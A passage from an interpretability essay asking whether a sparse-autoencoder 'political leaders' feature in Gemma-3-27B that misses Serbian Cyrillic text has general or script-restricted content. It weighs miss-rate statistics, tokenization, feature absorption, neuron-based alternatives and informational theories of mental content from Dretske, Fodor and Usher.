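An intervention gives some idea of what the script-bound parts do. Working with single neurons this time, the team took those associated with Hindi only in its normal spelling and replaced their activity with averages from English text. Llama-3.2-1B then often switched from Hindi to fluent English, as one would expect if these neurons help set the output language. If a network has dedicated units that encode script, a feature for political leaders doesn't have to encode it too, although it still might.

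### How often labelled features miss Serbian

To test the labels, Karne collected pairs of a feature and a sentence where the feature fired on both the English original and its Russian paraphrase. Since the two texts differ in language, script and wording, this is good evidence that the feature responds to something in the subject matter. Claude then sorted the features' labels, and Karne kept only those that described subject matter rather than spelling, formatting or particular tokens. At layer 53 this removed 45% of the labels.

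The miss rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which the feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence. (The term is slightly generous, because when Karne inspected 60 misses by hand, only 58% of the sentences contained the labelled concept even partly.) Here are the rates in per cent, with 95% intervals for the ratio in the last column:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
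|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 (0.91 to 1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 (1.23 to 1.48) |

At layer 16, the features miss Serbian sentences at the same rate in both scripts. By layer 53, they miss over a third of the Cyrillic sentences and about a quarter of the Latin ones, while missing fewer reworded English sentences than at layer 16.

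The selection rule accounts for part of the gap between English and Serbian. A pair entered the pool only if the feature had already fired on the sentence in both English and Russian, which favors the English paraphrase and the Russian original over the Serbian versions. The often-quoted figure that features miss Serbian four times as often as English therefore exaggerates the difference. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection, which relied on one text in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic.

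That comparison also holds up when the analysis changes. With labels from Gemini Flash Lite instead of Claude Sonnet, the ratio at layer 53 is 1.36. The gap remains without the sorting of labels, with the Serbian paraphrases, and within each subject area. In Gemma-3-12B the ratio rises from 1.05 in the earliest layer tested to 1.33 in the last, and in Gemma-3-1B from 1.00 to 1.18. The 1B model is much worse at Serbian in either script, missing 49% of Latin and 58% of Cyrillic sentences in its last tested layer.

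Features in the early layers are less selective. At layer 16, the features in the pool fired on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, compared with about one in twenty at layer 53. This may be one reason the gap is missing in the early layers, since a feature that responds to many things will rarely miss a sentence in any script.

Work on other languages points to another reason. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. A simple classifier given averaged activations from Llama-3.1-8B could barely distinguish the two forms in the early layers, but it made almost no mistakes in the later layers. They also traced the choice of script to a few attention heads, separate parts of a layer's attention step. When they copied the activity of five heads in layers 20 to 30 from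 a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on romanized Hindi, the model wrote in Devanagari every time.

Late layers prepare the next token, and each token belongs to one script. So a feature at layer 53 of 62 may be partly about a subject and partly about the words the model is likely to write on it. This is a guess about feature 3041, because Gurgurov and colleagues did not examine sparse autoencoder features or Serbian.

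### Tokens and training text

Something other than meaning must cause the script gap. The tokenizer is the obvious candidate, since Serbian takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic. Karne counted the extra tokens each of the 300 sentences needs in Cyrillic (5.4 on average) and correlated that count with the overlap between the two versions. The correlation was −0.17, so the extra tokens account for about 3% of the variation. The earlier study, which used shorter sentences, found no meaningful relationship.

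This is weaker evidence against a tokenizer explanation than it seems. The test measures the overlap of all active features, averaged over the layers, but the misses that need explaining involve labelled features in the late layers. The test also compares Serbian sentences only with each other. If Cyrillic tokens cause problems simply because they are rarer or less informative, they will do so in every sentence, and a correlation across sentences won't detect the effect.

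Karne favours the explanation that features work best on the forms of writing the model saw most in training. English is the main language of 40 to 45% of pages in recent releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6 to 7% and Serbian for 0.2 to 0.27%. An estimated 70% of Serbian use is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic. If that split applies to web pages, Serbian Cyrillic makes up 0.06 to 0.08% of them, and English is at least 500 times as common. Miss rates rise as these shares fall, and are lowest for English, followed by Russian, Latin-script Serbian and Serbian Cyrillic.

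These figures are rough, and none describes the text Google trained Gemma on. The 70:30 split comes from a 2016 news item about a panel debate held by RNIDS, Serbia's internet domain registry. In an earlier study, Karne had assumed that people use the scripts about equally. According to RNIDS's *Cyribusters 2 dispels excuses for not using Cyrillic script*, participants in the next debate agreed that Latin script dominates everyday writing, even though the constitution prescribes Cyrillic for official use. They also complained about "shorn" Latin, in which people type s, c and z for š, č and ž. Karne's test sentences keep the accents, so some of the Latin-script Serbian on the web doesn't match them. Croatian, however, is always written in Latin letters and is so close to Serbian that speakers of one can read the other. A model trained on a lot of Croatian has in effect had extra training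 on Latin-script Serbian, so the real imbalance could be much larger than 70:30.

There is no sign of a smaller gap for political subjects, even though officials are supposed to use Cyrillic, which might have narrowed it. Pooled over the four layers, the ratio is 1.21 for politics and law and 1.14 for science and technology, though the intervals overlap.

A ranking of four kinds of text is also weak evidence for any one cause. Ranking them by tokens per word gives the same order, as expected, because tokenizers give long tokens to strings that are common in the text they were built from. Scarce training text might even cause the damage through tokenization.

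Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't settle whether feature 3041's inactivity is a mistake. The model may have learned to detect political leaders in general but do it poorly in forms that were rare in its training data, or it may have learned to detect them only in the forms that were common there.

### What a pooled rate hides

The 34.6% miss rate at layer 53 comes from 1,392 pairs involving 555 different features. That is only about two and a half sentences per feature, so the rate describes the features as a group and is weak evidence about any one of them. The same rate would result if every feature missed about 35% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences on its subject, or if 35% of the features missed all such sentences and the rest missed none (assuming each feature has the same number of sentences).

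The best description of a feature depends on how consistently it misses Serbian Cyrillic. A feature that always misses it has a real boundary there, and restricted content describes it well. If a feature fires on two out of three Cyrillic sentences about its subject, it is much more natural to say that it represents the subject but is unreliable in that script.

Features tested on at least two sentences could help to separate the possibilities:

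| Result on two Serbian Cyrillic sentences | If every feature misses 35% of the time | If 35% of features always miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses both | 12% of features | 35% |
| Misses one | 46% | 0% |
| Misses neither | 42% | 65% |

Karne does not report this breakdown, but the published interval suggests that features probably do differ in how often they miss Serbian Cyrillic. If every feature had the same chance of missing and the pairs were independent, the 1,392 pairs would give a 95% interval of roughly 32 to 37%. The study's interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling whole features along with all their sentences, is wider, at 30.7 to 38.6%, which suggests that misses are concentrated in certain features. The interval alone doesn't show how much the features differ, because its width also depends on how unevenly the sentences are spread over them.

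Pooling also hides cases in which a feature missed only the Latin version. Feature 8424 at layer 40, "diseases and conditions", fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic but not on the Serbian Latin version. The difference of nine percentage points between the scripts at layer 53 is what remains after cases like this are subtracted from cases like feature 3041. It amounts to about 125 pairs, so the number of pairs in which a feature missed only the Cyrillic version could be much higher. Anyone who gives feature 3041 a content that excludes Serbian Cyrillic should, by the same reasoning, give feature 8424 a content that excludes Serbian in Latin script. Training share can't easily explain that second exclusion, because Latin is the more common script, whereas an unreliable detector would sometimes fail on either one.

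A single silence can't show which kind of feature 3041 is. If misses were independent, a feature that misses 35% of the time would stay silent on five Cyrillic sentences in a row about once in 200 trials. Five silences would be fairly good evidence of a boundary if someone had chosen the feature in advance, but in a search through all 555 features, about three would pass the same test by chance.

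## Other reasons a feature may stay silent

Feature 3041's silence on the Cyrillic sentence is evidence about its content only if nothing more mundane explains it. Several such explanations are possible, and some involve no error inside the model. The label may have been wrong, the feature may have scored just under its threshold or fired at an earlier word, another feature may have fired in its place, or the model may not have understood the sentence.

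### Labels that were wrong from the start

Karne checked 60 misses by hand, 15 from each of the four layers with labels. Each came from a different feature, and the two Serbian scripts had about equal shares. The check consisted of two questions, which Karne answered with yes, partly or no (95% intervals in brackets):

| Question | Yes | Yes or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label describe the passages on which the feature fires most strongly? | 83% (72 to 91) | 92% (82 to 96) |
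| Is the labelled concept present in the sentence the feature missed? | 42% (30 to 54) | 58% (46 to 70) |

So the labels nearly always fitted the kind of passage they came from, but in about two out of five misses the text did not contain the labelled concept. Other examples in the study show how this can happen. A layer-31 feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in every form except Serbian Cyrillic. If we take the label literally, the feature was correctly silent in Cyrillic and fired wrongly on the other three versions. It seems more likely that the feature responds to something broader, such as crises that officials have to handle, and that the label names only the most typical case.

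The check is limited because Karne was the only annotator and could see the layer and script of each miss, and because 15 cases per layer are too few to compare layers. It also covered only misses. The labelled concept may be absent just as often from sentences on which a feature fires in all four forms. If so, the labels are poor in general, and their faults are not specifically linked to features staying silent.

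A wrong label also can't explain why features miss Cyrillic more than Latin. The two versions share the label and the words, so whatever the feature really responds to, something about the script or its effects made the difference. Feature 3041's own label looks fairly safe, since Hu was a political leader and two labelling models agreed. (They may have agreed partly because they saw similar passages.)

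### Just under the threshold

Feature 3041 may have come close to firing without reaching its threshold. Karne gives no scores for silent features, but we can roughly estimate from the margins of the active ones how small a change would stop them from firing.

At layer 31, 11.6% of active features were within a tenth of their thresholds. A fall of about 9% in every score would silence all of them, because 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. At layer 53, features fired on 74.4% of the Latin-script Serbian sentences and 65.4% of the Cyrillic ones. The difference is nine percentage points, or about 12% of the Latin-script rate. If the margins at layer 53 resemble those at layer 31, a fall of about a tenth in every score would alone produce a gap of that size.

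The real pattern can't be quite so simple, since some features miss only the Latin version. But the estimate shows that a small, general loss of strength would be enough to produce a gap in firing rates, even if no feature had a sharp boundary at Serbian Cyrillic.

The threshold belongs to the SAE, and the language model doesn't use it. In normal operation, the model's later layers receive the whole activation vector whether or not the SAE counts a feature as active. If feature 3041 scored 95% of its threshold, the SAE would output zero for it, but the model might still be using the information.

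But a score just below a feature's threshold could mean either that the concept was weakly present or that it was absent. In the toy example with features A, B and C, the vector (8, 0) points exactly in A's direction, yet feature C scored 4.8 against a threshold of 5. C's whole score came from the overlap between its direction and A's. Thresholds help to screen out this sort of interference.

### Firing at an earlier word

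Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, which is usually the full stop. The original sentences average 26 tokens in English, 40 in Latin-script Serbian and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic, so feature 3041 could have fired at the name "Hu" and stopped long before the end. That would hardly count as failing to detect the subject, because a feature isn't expected to keep firing on every later word.

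Another possible reason is that the labels describe a feature where it activates most strongly, which for political leaders is probably at a name or a title, while the test measures its activation at the full stop.

For the feature to fire at the full stop, attention must carry information about the subject forward from the earlier words. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this kind of transfer in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller and older Google model, which was asked for the first letter of a word. Past layer 17, interfering with the model's activity at the word had little effect, because attention had already moved the letter to the position where the model would answer. If this transfer works less well in Serbian Cyrillic, a late feature could be silent at the full stop even though the model had registered the subject earlier.

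However, both Serbian versions end in the same punctuation, so reading only the last token puts them at the same disadvantage unless something about Cyrillic hinders the transfer. The extra tokens might, but Karne did not test this.

### Another feature in its place

A concept can also be split across more than one feature. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words that begin with L: feature 7112 responded to the lower-case letter and feature 7657 to the capital. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it does little harm if they know about both features. But someone who had found only the first and labelled it "starts with L" would take its silence on "LIFT" for an error. Since this SAE split a concept by how a single letter is written, it would not be very surprising if an SAE split "political leaders" by script.

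Feature absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510 at layer 3 of the same model appears to detect words that begin with S and fires on most of them, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires on that word instead.

This happens because SAEs are trained to use few features at a time. Suppose 25 words in a 100-word text begin with S, and five of those are "short". If the SAE has one feature for the letter and one for the word, and both fire on "short", there are 25 + 5 = 30 firings. But the direction of the "short" feature can include the "starts with S" direction. Then the letter feature can stay silent on "short", and the SAE needs only 20 + 5 = 25 firings, with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these proportions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of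 them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the second stayed silent whenever the first was present.

They also showed that Gemma still had the first letter of "short" and was using it, even though the feature for that letter was silent. The direction of feature 1085 is only slightly aligned with "starts with S", about a fifth as much as that of feature 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes roughly as much of the letter direction. Switching off feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer. When the researchers first removed the letter direction from the feature, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

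If this happened to feature 3041, the feature that took over would have to be a narrower one that occurs only when political leaders are the subject. A feature for Serbian Cyrillic in general doesn't qualify, because most Serbian Cyrillic text is about other things. A feature for Chinese leaders does, but it would probably silence feature 3041 in all four versions. The remaining candidate is something like "political news in Serbian Cyrillic", but an SAE with 16,384 features at a layer is unlikely to have one for such a rare kind of text. Karne suggests instead that a more general feature might fire when the model is less certain, but did not examine which features replaced the silent ones.

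On the other hand, we should expect gaps in SAEs like these. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, whose features rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. The cleanest letter features came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 features active at once in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The SAEs in the Serbian study have roughly ten to twenty. However, Chanin and colleagues studied the spelling of single words, so their findings may not carry over to the subject of a sentence, and their measure of absorption does not work in late layers such as the one that contains feature 3041.

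In the experiment on absorption with artificial data, the encoder made the broader feature fire only when the general concept was present without the specific one, but the direction the decoder added when the feature fired was that of the general concept. The firing conditions therefore suggest that the feature's content is restricted, while the direction suggests that it is general. Chanin and colleagues say such features fail to fire where they should, which assumes that the general content is the right one.

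### Whether the model understood the sentence

Feature 3041 may stay silent on Serbian Cyrillic because Gemma-3-27B processes it poorly. Similarly, a person who can't read Cyrillic wouldn't react to a president's name written in it, but we wouldn't conclude that their concept of a president covers only presidents whose names are written in Latin letters.

Karne did not test whether the model understood the sentences. A translation test like the one Verma and colleagues ran on romanized text would have been useful. Indirect evidence suggests that the model understood at least a good deal. Most active features stay active when the script changes. The feature also fired on the Latin version, so Serbian vocabulary and grammar were evidently not the obstacle. The name probably wasn't either, because Russian and Serbian Cyrillic normally both spell "Hu" as "Ху" and the feature fired on the Russian.

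But the model may have understood the text only partly. It could have worked out that someone was urging developing countries to do something without connecting "Ху" with the president of China. The information that feature 3041 depends on may then never have reached layer 53. On the general reading this is still a miss, but the failure would lie in the earlier layers, and it would be strange to narrow what a late feature represents because of it.

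### How reliable features are on familiar text

Features also fail to fire on some text that closely resembles passages on which they do fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied this without relying on labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets on which it fires and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

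In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94. With a million features, it fell to between 0.85 and 0.87. Some features that looked easy to interpret also had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features whose automatic descriptions predicted their firing very well, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for passages on which the feature did fire. So most of the failures were due to the features themselves. If anything, the averages make the features look more reliable than they are, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and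 those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. In the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the features.

They treat absorption as a special case of low sensitivity. The Matryoshka SAE, a newer type, is meant to avoid the problems that come with having more features, but its sensitivity also fell with size.

These results give a rough idea of how often features normally stay silent. At layer 53, Karne's features missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences, which is close to the failure rate that Tian and colleagues found in their smaller SAEs. The models and methods differ, so the agreement may be partly luck. But this ordinary failure rate is far below the 34.6% miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic sentences at the same layer.

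However, sensitivity doesn't show whether a feature's content is general. A model that imitates English snippets will normally write more English, so a feature that responds to political leaders only in English could get a perfect score without ever being tested on Serbian. Tian and colleagues say that their method works like a perfect description of the examples that covers nothing broader, which means it measures how reliably a feature responds to a restricted content.

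### Is an SAE feature the right vehicle?

This raises the question of whether feature 3041 is the right thing to ask about. Researchers had similar doubts about neurons before SAEs became popular. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found that the passages that activated it most strongly had a clear theme within each dataset, but the theme changed between datasets. Someone who had looked at only one dataset would have given the neuron a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

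Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count this among the observations that led researchers away from neurons. Anthropic (2023) described another, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. But an SAE feature labeled using a single, mostly English collection of text can produce the same illusion as the neuron in BERT.

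SAE features also depend on the training run. Two SAEs can learn different features from the same data if their weights start from different random values, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of the method. In the toy example, feature C alone rebuilds the vector (6, 8), but so do features A and B together, with outputs of 6 and 8. Joshi and colleagues point out that an SAE supplies a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well, but that this doesn't establish that the set is unique. Another run on Gemma's activations might have produced a "political leaders" feature that fires on all four versions of the sentence about Hu. It would then be hard to draw any conclusion about the model from the silence of feature 3041 alone.

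A plausible label doesn't remove this worry. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "responses" in the salmon's brain because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

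Neurons, the hidden units in each layer's MLP, are at least part of the model itself, and in late 2026 several researchers argued for going back to them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. On this account, much of what looks like a random mixture results from gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

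Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's activity. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, though the two subjects otherwise have little in common. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

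Individual neurons may still be too small a unit for a concept like political leaders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each of those neurons is easy to understand, the subject of a sentence could be spread over many of them.

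Neither SAE features nor neurons are clearly the best way to detect a concept. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on the same activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but generally better than a keyword search. When a classifier can find something that a feature or neuron misses, the information is in the model, but the chosen unit does not detect it.

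Studying neurons instead of SAE features would rule out some explanations for silence, namely the SAE's threshold, absorption caused by SAE training, and possible differences between SAEs. But a neuron can still have a bad description, fire at an earlier word, or receive nothing useful from layers that process the text incorrectly. Its content can also be in doubt. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages do, and doubts that much in interpretability depends on the answer. That may be right if the aim is to count such neurons, but choosing between general and restricted content for feature 3041 requires deciding whether political leaders in two scripts are one thing or two.

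## Informational theories: what firing indicates

Informational theories are attempts to explain what a state represents using probabilities alone. On these theories, feature 3041 represents political leaders if its firing is the right kind of evidence that a text is about political leaders. The theories suit language models well because the probabilities are easy to measure there.

### Certainty, and no room for error

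Fred Dretske gave the strictest version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarise its central condition. A signal R carries the information that X, under background conditions k, if and only if

P(X | R, k) = 1 and P(X | k) < 1

For Dretske, a signal carries the information that X only if it makes X certain and X was not certain already. A petrol gauge with sound wiring makes it certain that the tank is empty if its needle drops to zero only when the tank is empty. A signal that makes it certain that there is a dog in the room also makes it certain that there is an animal in the room, so Dretske needed a rule for choosing between them. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* describes the rule as, roughly, that a state's content is the most specific fact it makes certain.

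On this view, a state represents X only if its occurrence makes X certain, so it can't occur while X is false, and error is impossible. Artiga and Sebastián add that hardly any state in nature guarantees another this strictly. A feature's firing doesn't guarantee that its subject is present either. At layer 53, the features that Karne tested fired on 5.5% of unrelated English sentences.

The condition also has the odd consequence that a feature's content depends on which texts it doesn't fire on. Suppose a tidier feature fires only on texts about political leaders, and never on Serbian Cyrillic. Its firing makes it certain that the text is about political leaders and not in Serbian Cyrillic. That is more specific than being about political leaders, so it is the feature's content. But if the feature fires on even one Serbian Cyrillic text about a president, that certainty is gone, and the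 feature's content is only that the text is about political leaders.

### The learning period

Dretske tried to allow for error by applying the condition only while the state acquires its content. Suppose a teacher trains someone to recognise dogs, in good light and with a clear view, and corrects every response to a fox or a stuffed dog. By the end of training, a certain state in the learner's brain occurs only when a dog is there. This training fixes what the state represents, and from then on it can be wrong. If a fox sets it off at dusk a week later, the learner has mistaken a fox for a dog.

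One of Fodor's two objections in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, is that learning has no clear end. Children mix right and wrong uses of a word for a long time, and nothing marks the point at which a wrong use stops being part of learning and becomes a mistake.

The more serious objection concerns foxes that the learner never met. The fox that set off the state after the lessons would also have set it off the day before they ended, if it had happened to walk past. So we could just as well say that the learner acquired a state for "dog or fox", and that the fox at dusk was no mistake. It is tempting to reply that the teacher meant to teach "dog". But the teacher's intentions already have content, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain. (In later work Dretske relied more on function.)

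A language model seems to avoid the complaint about children, because its learning stops at a definite moment. Developers train the model, fix its weights and release it, and later use doesn't change the released copy. But feature 3041 has at least two such moments, because Google trained the model before McDougall and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder that picks out the feature. If the feature's content was fixed when the model's training ended, it was fixed before the feature had a threshold to pass, and so before anything counted as its firing.

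Neither training period had the kind of teacher Dretske's theory requires. Training corrected the language model when it gave a low probability to the actual next token, and corrected the autoencoder when it reconstructed activation vectors badly or used too many features. No step corrected feature 3041 for firing on a text about a bishop, or for not firing on one about a president. We therefore have no reason to think that its firing guaranteed, at any stage, that the text was about a president.

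Fodor's fox is also more troublesome here, because researchers could test what would have happened during training. A single late training step usually changes the weights very little. Researchers could run the Serbian Cyrillic sentence about Hu through a copy of the model from just before the end of training, and feature 3041 very probably wouldn't fire there either. If a state's content includes whatever would have activated it during learning, it seems that the content excludes whatever wouldn't have, and that the feature learned the restricted content.

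Isaac (2018) instead proposes to explain misrepresentation through violations of an assumption in information theory. The assumption is that the statistics of a source are stable, so that a long enough sample represents the whole. For a language model, the obvious violation is text unlike anything in its training data. This might explain the error for a script absent from that data. But the training data probably contained some Serbian Cyrillic, and if the feature didn't fire on it during training, its not firing now is consistent with the training statistics.

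### The best match

Later theories give up the demand for certainty. On these theories a state represents whatever it matches best, and it is wrong when something else sets it off. Marius Usher's version, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), measures the match between a state R and a thing S by their mutual information:

MI(R; S) = log [P(R | S) / P(R)] = log [P(S | R) / P(S)]

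The two fractions are equal by Bayes's theorem. The value is zero if S makes no difference to how often R occurs, and it rises as each becomes a better sign of the other. Usher requires S to score higher with R than any other thing does, and R to score higher with S than any other state does. P(R) is the same for every thing we compare, so the thing with the highest P(R | S) scores highest. If someone's dog symbol occurs in 90% of encounters with dogs and 10% of encounters with foxes, it represents dogs and is in error when it occurs with foxes.

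On this kind of theory, a symbol doesn't have to represent its most common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a related theory by Robert Rupert, which covers only natural kinds, such as biological species. In the example, one kind sets off a symbol in four of six encounters and another in three of three. The symbol represents the second kind because it sets off the symbol at a higher rate, even though the first has done so more times.

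Eliasmith (2005) defends a similar "statistical dependence hypothesis", which says that a symbol represents whatever it best matches across all stimulus conditions. The symbol misrepresents when its best match under particular conditions is something else, as a dog symbol's may be a cat on a dark night. Eliasmith excludes candidate contents such as "dog, or cat on a dark night" because they include a condition, so nobody can measure how well they match across all conditions. Whether this also excludes "political leaders, except in Serbian Cyrillic" depends on whether script is a condition, like the light, or a property of the thing itself, like a dog's fur.

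Usher's formula scores one state against one thing. Information theorists usually take an average over every combination:

I(F; C) = Σ P(f, c) log [P(f, c) / (P(f) P(c))]

Here f is firing or silence, c is the presence or absence of the proposed content, and the sum runs over the four combinations. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. This average suits the Serbian case better because it includes what silence indicates as well as what firing indicates.

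### What firing and silence are worth in each script

Karne also measured how often the features fired on each sentence's unrelated partner. Karne used these rates only to confirm that the features are selective, so the calculations from here on go beyond the study. The table shows the firing rates at layer 53. The firing ratio is the firing rate on the same content divided by the firing rate on unrelated sentences. The silence ratio is calculated the same way, using the rates at which the features did not fire.

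| Form | Fires on same content | Fires on unrelated sentence | Firing ratio | Silence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (reworded) | 92.7% | 5.5% | 17 | 0.08 |
| Russian | 84.6% | 4.9% | 17 | 0.16 |
| Serbian Latin | 74.4% | 4.7% | 16 | 0.27 |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 65.4% | 3.7% | 18 | 0.36 |

Firing is about equally good evidence in all four forms. The features fire less often on Serbian Cyrillic, but they also fire less often on unrelated sentences in that script, and the two differences roughly cancel. Silence is much weaker evidence in Serbian Cyrillic, where the silence ratio is 34.6/96.3, or 0.36, than in English, where it is 7.3/94.5, or 0.08.

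Suppose one text in ten is about a feature's subject. If the feature fires on a text, the probability that the text is about that subject rises to about 65% in English and 66% in Serbian Cyrillic. If the feature doesn't fire, the probability falls to 0.9% in English but only to 3.8% in Serbian Cyrillic. An auditor who applied the 0.9% figure to a Cyrillic text would underestimate the chance that it is about the subject by a factor of more than four.

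The firing ratios are uncertain because they depend on only a few false alarms. The 95% interval for firing on unrelated sentences runs from 2.1 to 9.0% in English and from 1.3 to 6.3% in Cyrillic, so ratios of 10 or 40 are also plausible. With Gemini's labels, which led to a different selection of features, the ratio falls to about 5 for both English and Cyrillic. The silence ratios hardly change, at 0.10 for English and 0.35 for Cyrillic.

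The equal firing ratios support general content. On the restricted reading, every firing of a feature on its subject in Serbian Cyrillic is an error. Yet these supposed errors indicate the subject just as reliably as the feature's correct firings in English.

### When to add a rare form

A best-match theory needs a rule to decide whether a rare form of text, in which the feature fires less often, still belongs to the feature's content. Suppose the content already covers English texts on the subject. The feature fires on a share *a* of these, a share *b* of unrelated texts, and a share *f* of texts on the subject in the rare form.

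If the content includes the rare form, we expect the feature to fire there at rate *a*. If it doesn't, those texts are like any other unrelated text, and we expect rate *b*. Each firing is therefore a/b times as likely if the form is included, and each silence is (1 − b)/(1 − a) times as likely if it is excluded. Taking logarithms turns these factors into scores that we can add up:

A = ln(a/b) and B = ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

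Including the form fits better if the firings outweigh the silences, so that f × A > (1 − f) × B. Rearranged, this gives the break-even rate:

f > B / (A + B)

When the form is rare, adding it to the content raises the average mutual information under exactly the same condition.

For English, a = 0.927 and b = 0.055, so A is 2.82, B is 2.56 and the break-even rate is about 48%. The features fired on 65.4% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences (interval 61.4 to 69.3%), which is above the break-even rate, so the pooled figures favour general content. Gemini's labels give the same result, with a break-even rate of 59% and a Cyrillic firing rate of 69.7%.

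Mutual information gives the same answer even if Serbian Cyrillic isn't rare. Suppose that a tenth of a collection is about political leaders and that the four forms are equally common. A feature with the pooled rates then shares 0.21 bits with "political leaders in any form" and 0.17 bits with "political leaders in any form except Serbian Cyrillic".

An individual feature could easily fall below the break-even rate. One that fired on only 20% of Serbian Cyrillic texts about its subject would be well below it, and in the same collection the restricted content would score higher, at 0.18 bits to 0.16. If the feature fired on one such text and not on four others, a content that leaves out Serbian Cyrillic would fit about 1,700 times better than one that includes it. We can't tell from the pooled rate how many features are like this.

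For feature 3041, we have only one example where it didn't fire. By the same arithmetic, this favours the restricted content by about 13 to 1, and a single firing on another Cyrillic sentence about a leader would more than cancel it. Even 13 to 1 overstates the evidence, because Karne chose the example because the feature didn't fire on it.

Karne's selection rule also inflates these firing rates. The 92.7% covers only sentences on which the feature had already fired in English and Russian, so the rate on all English texts about a feature's subject is probably lower. But a lower English rate would make the general content easier to defend. If it were 80%, the break-even rate would fall to 37%. Selection probably inflates the Cyrillic rate too, because a sentence that activates the feature in two languages is likely to activate it in a third. Reducing that rate in the same proportion gives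 56%, which is still above the break-even rate.

### Does the best match deserve to be called content?

The result depends on how we measure the match. If we choose the content with the highest P(R | S), as Usher's comparison of things does, we get "political leaders in English" rather than any wider category, because features fire most reliably in English, and this excludes even Russian. If we choose the content with the highest P(S | R) instead, the wider category always wins, just as "horse or cow at night" beat "horse", so we move from "political leaders" to "politics" and finally to "text".

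Roche and Sober prove a more general result of this kind. They ask whether a theory can ever assign the content X rather than "X or Y", and whether it can ever assign an outside cause, such as a dog, rather than something nearer in the causal chain, such as a pattern on the retina. None of the eight basic probabilistic theories they test, or the 240 combinations of them, can do both. A theory they build on average mutual information solves the disjunction problem but still assigns the nearer cause. They find one measure, based on squared probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test, and they don't recommend it.

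The nearest cause of feature 3041's firing is a score above its threshold, and no fact about the text can match the firing better than that. The calculations above avoided this problem only because they were restricted to properties of texts. That restriction is reasonable for someone writing a label, but a theory of content should explain why the feature represents the text rather than its own score.

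*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) allows a state to have two contents at once. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire at worm-shaped objects, which are often prey. On Collier's theory, which adds function to the statistics, the cells represent both the shape and the prey. The shape explains how the toad processes what it sees, and the prey explains why it snaps. When a distasteful red earthworm sets off the cells, they represent its shape correctly but misrepresent it as prey. If feature 3041 had both general and restricted content, not firing on Serbian Cyrillic would likewise be both a miss and a correct response, and an auditor would still have to decide which of the two matters.

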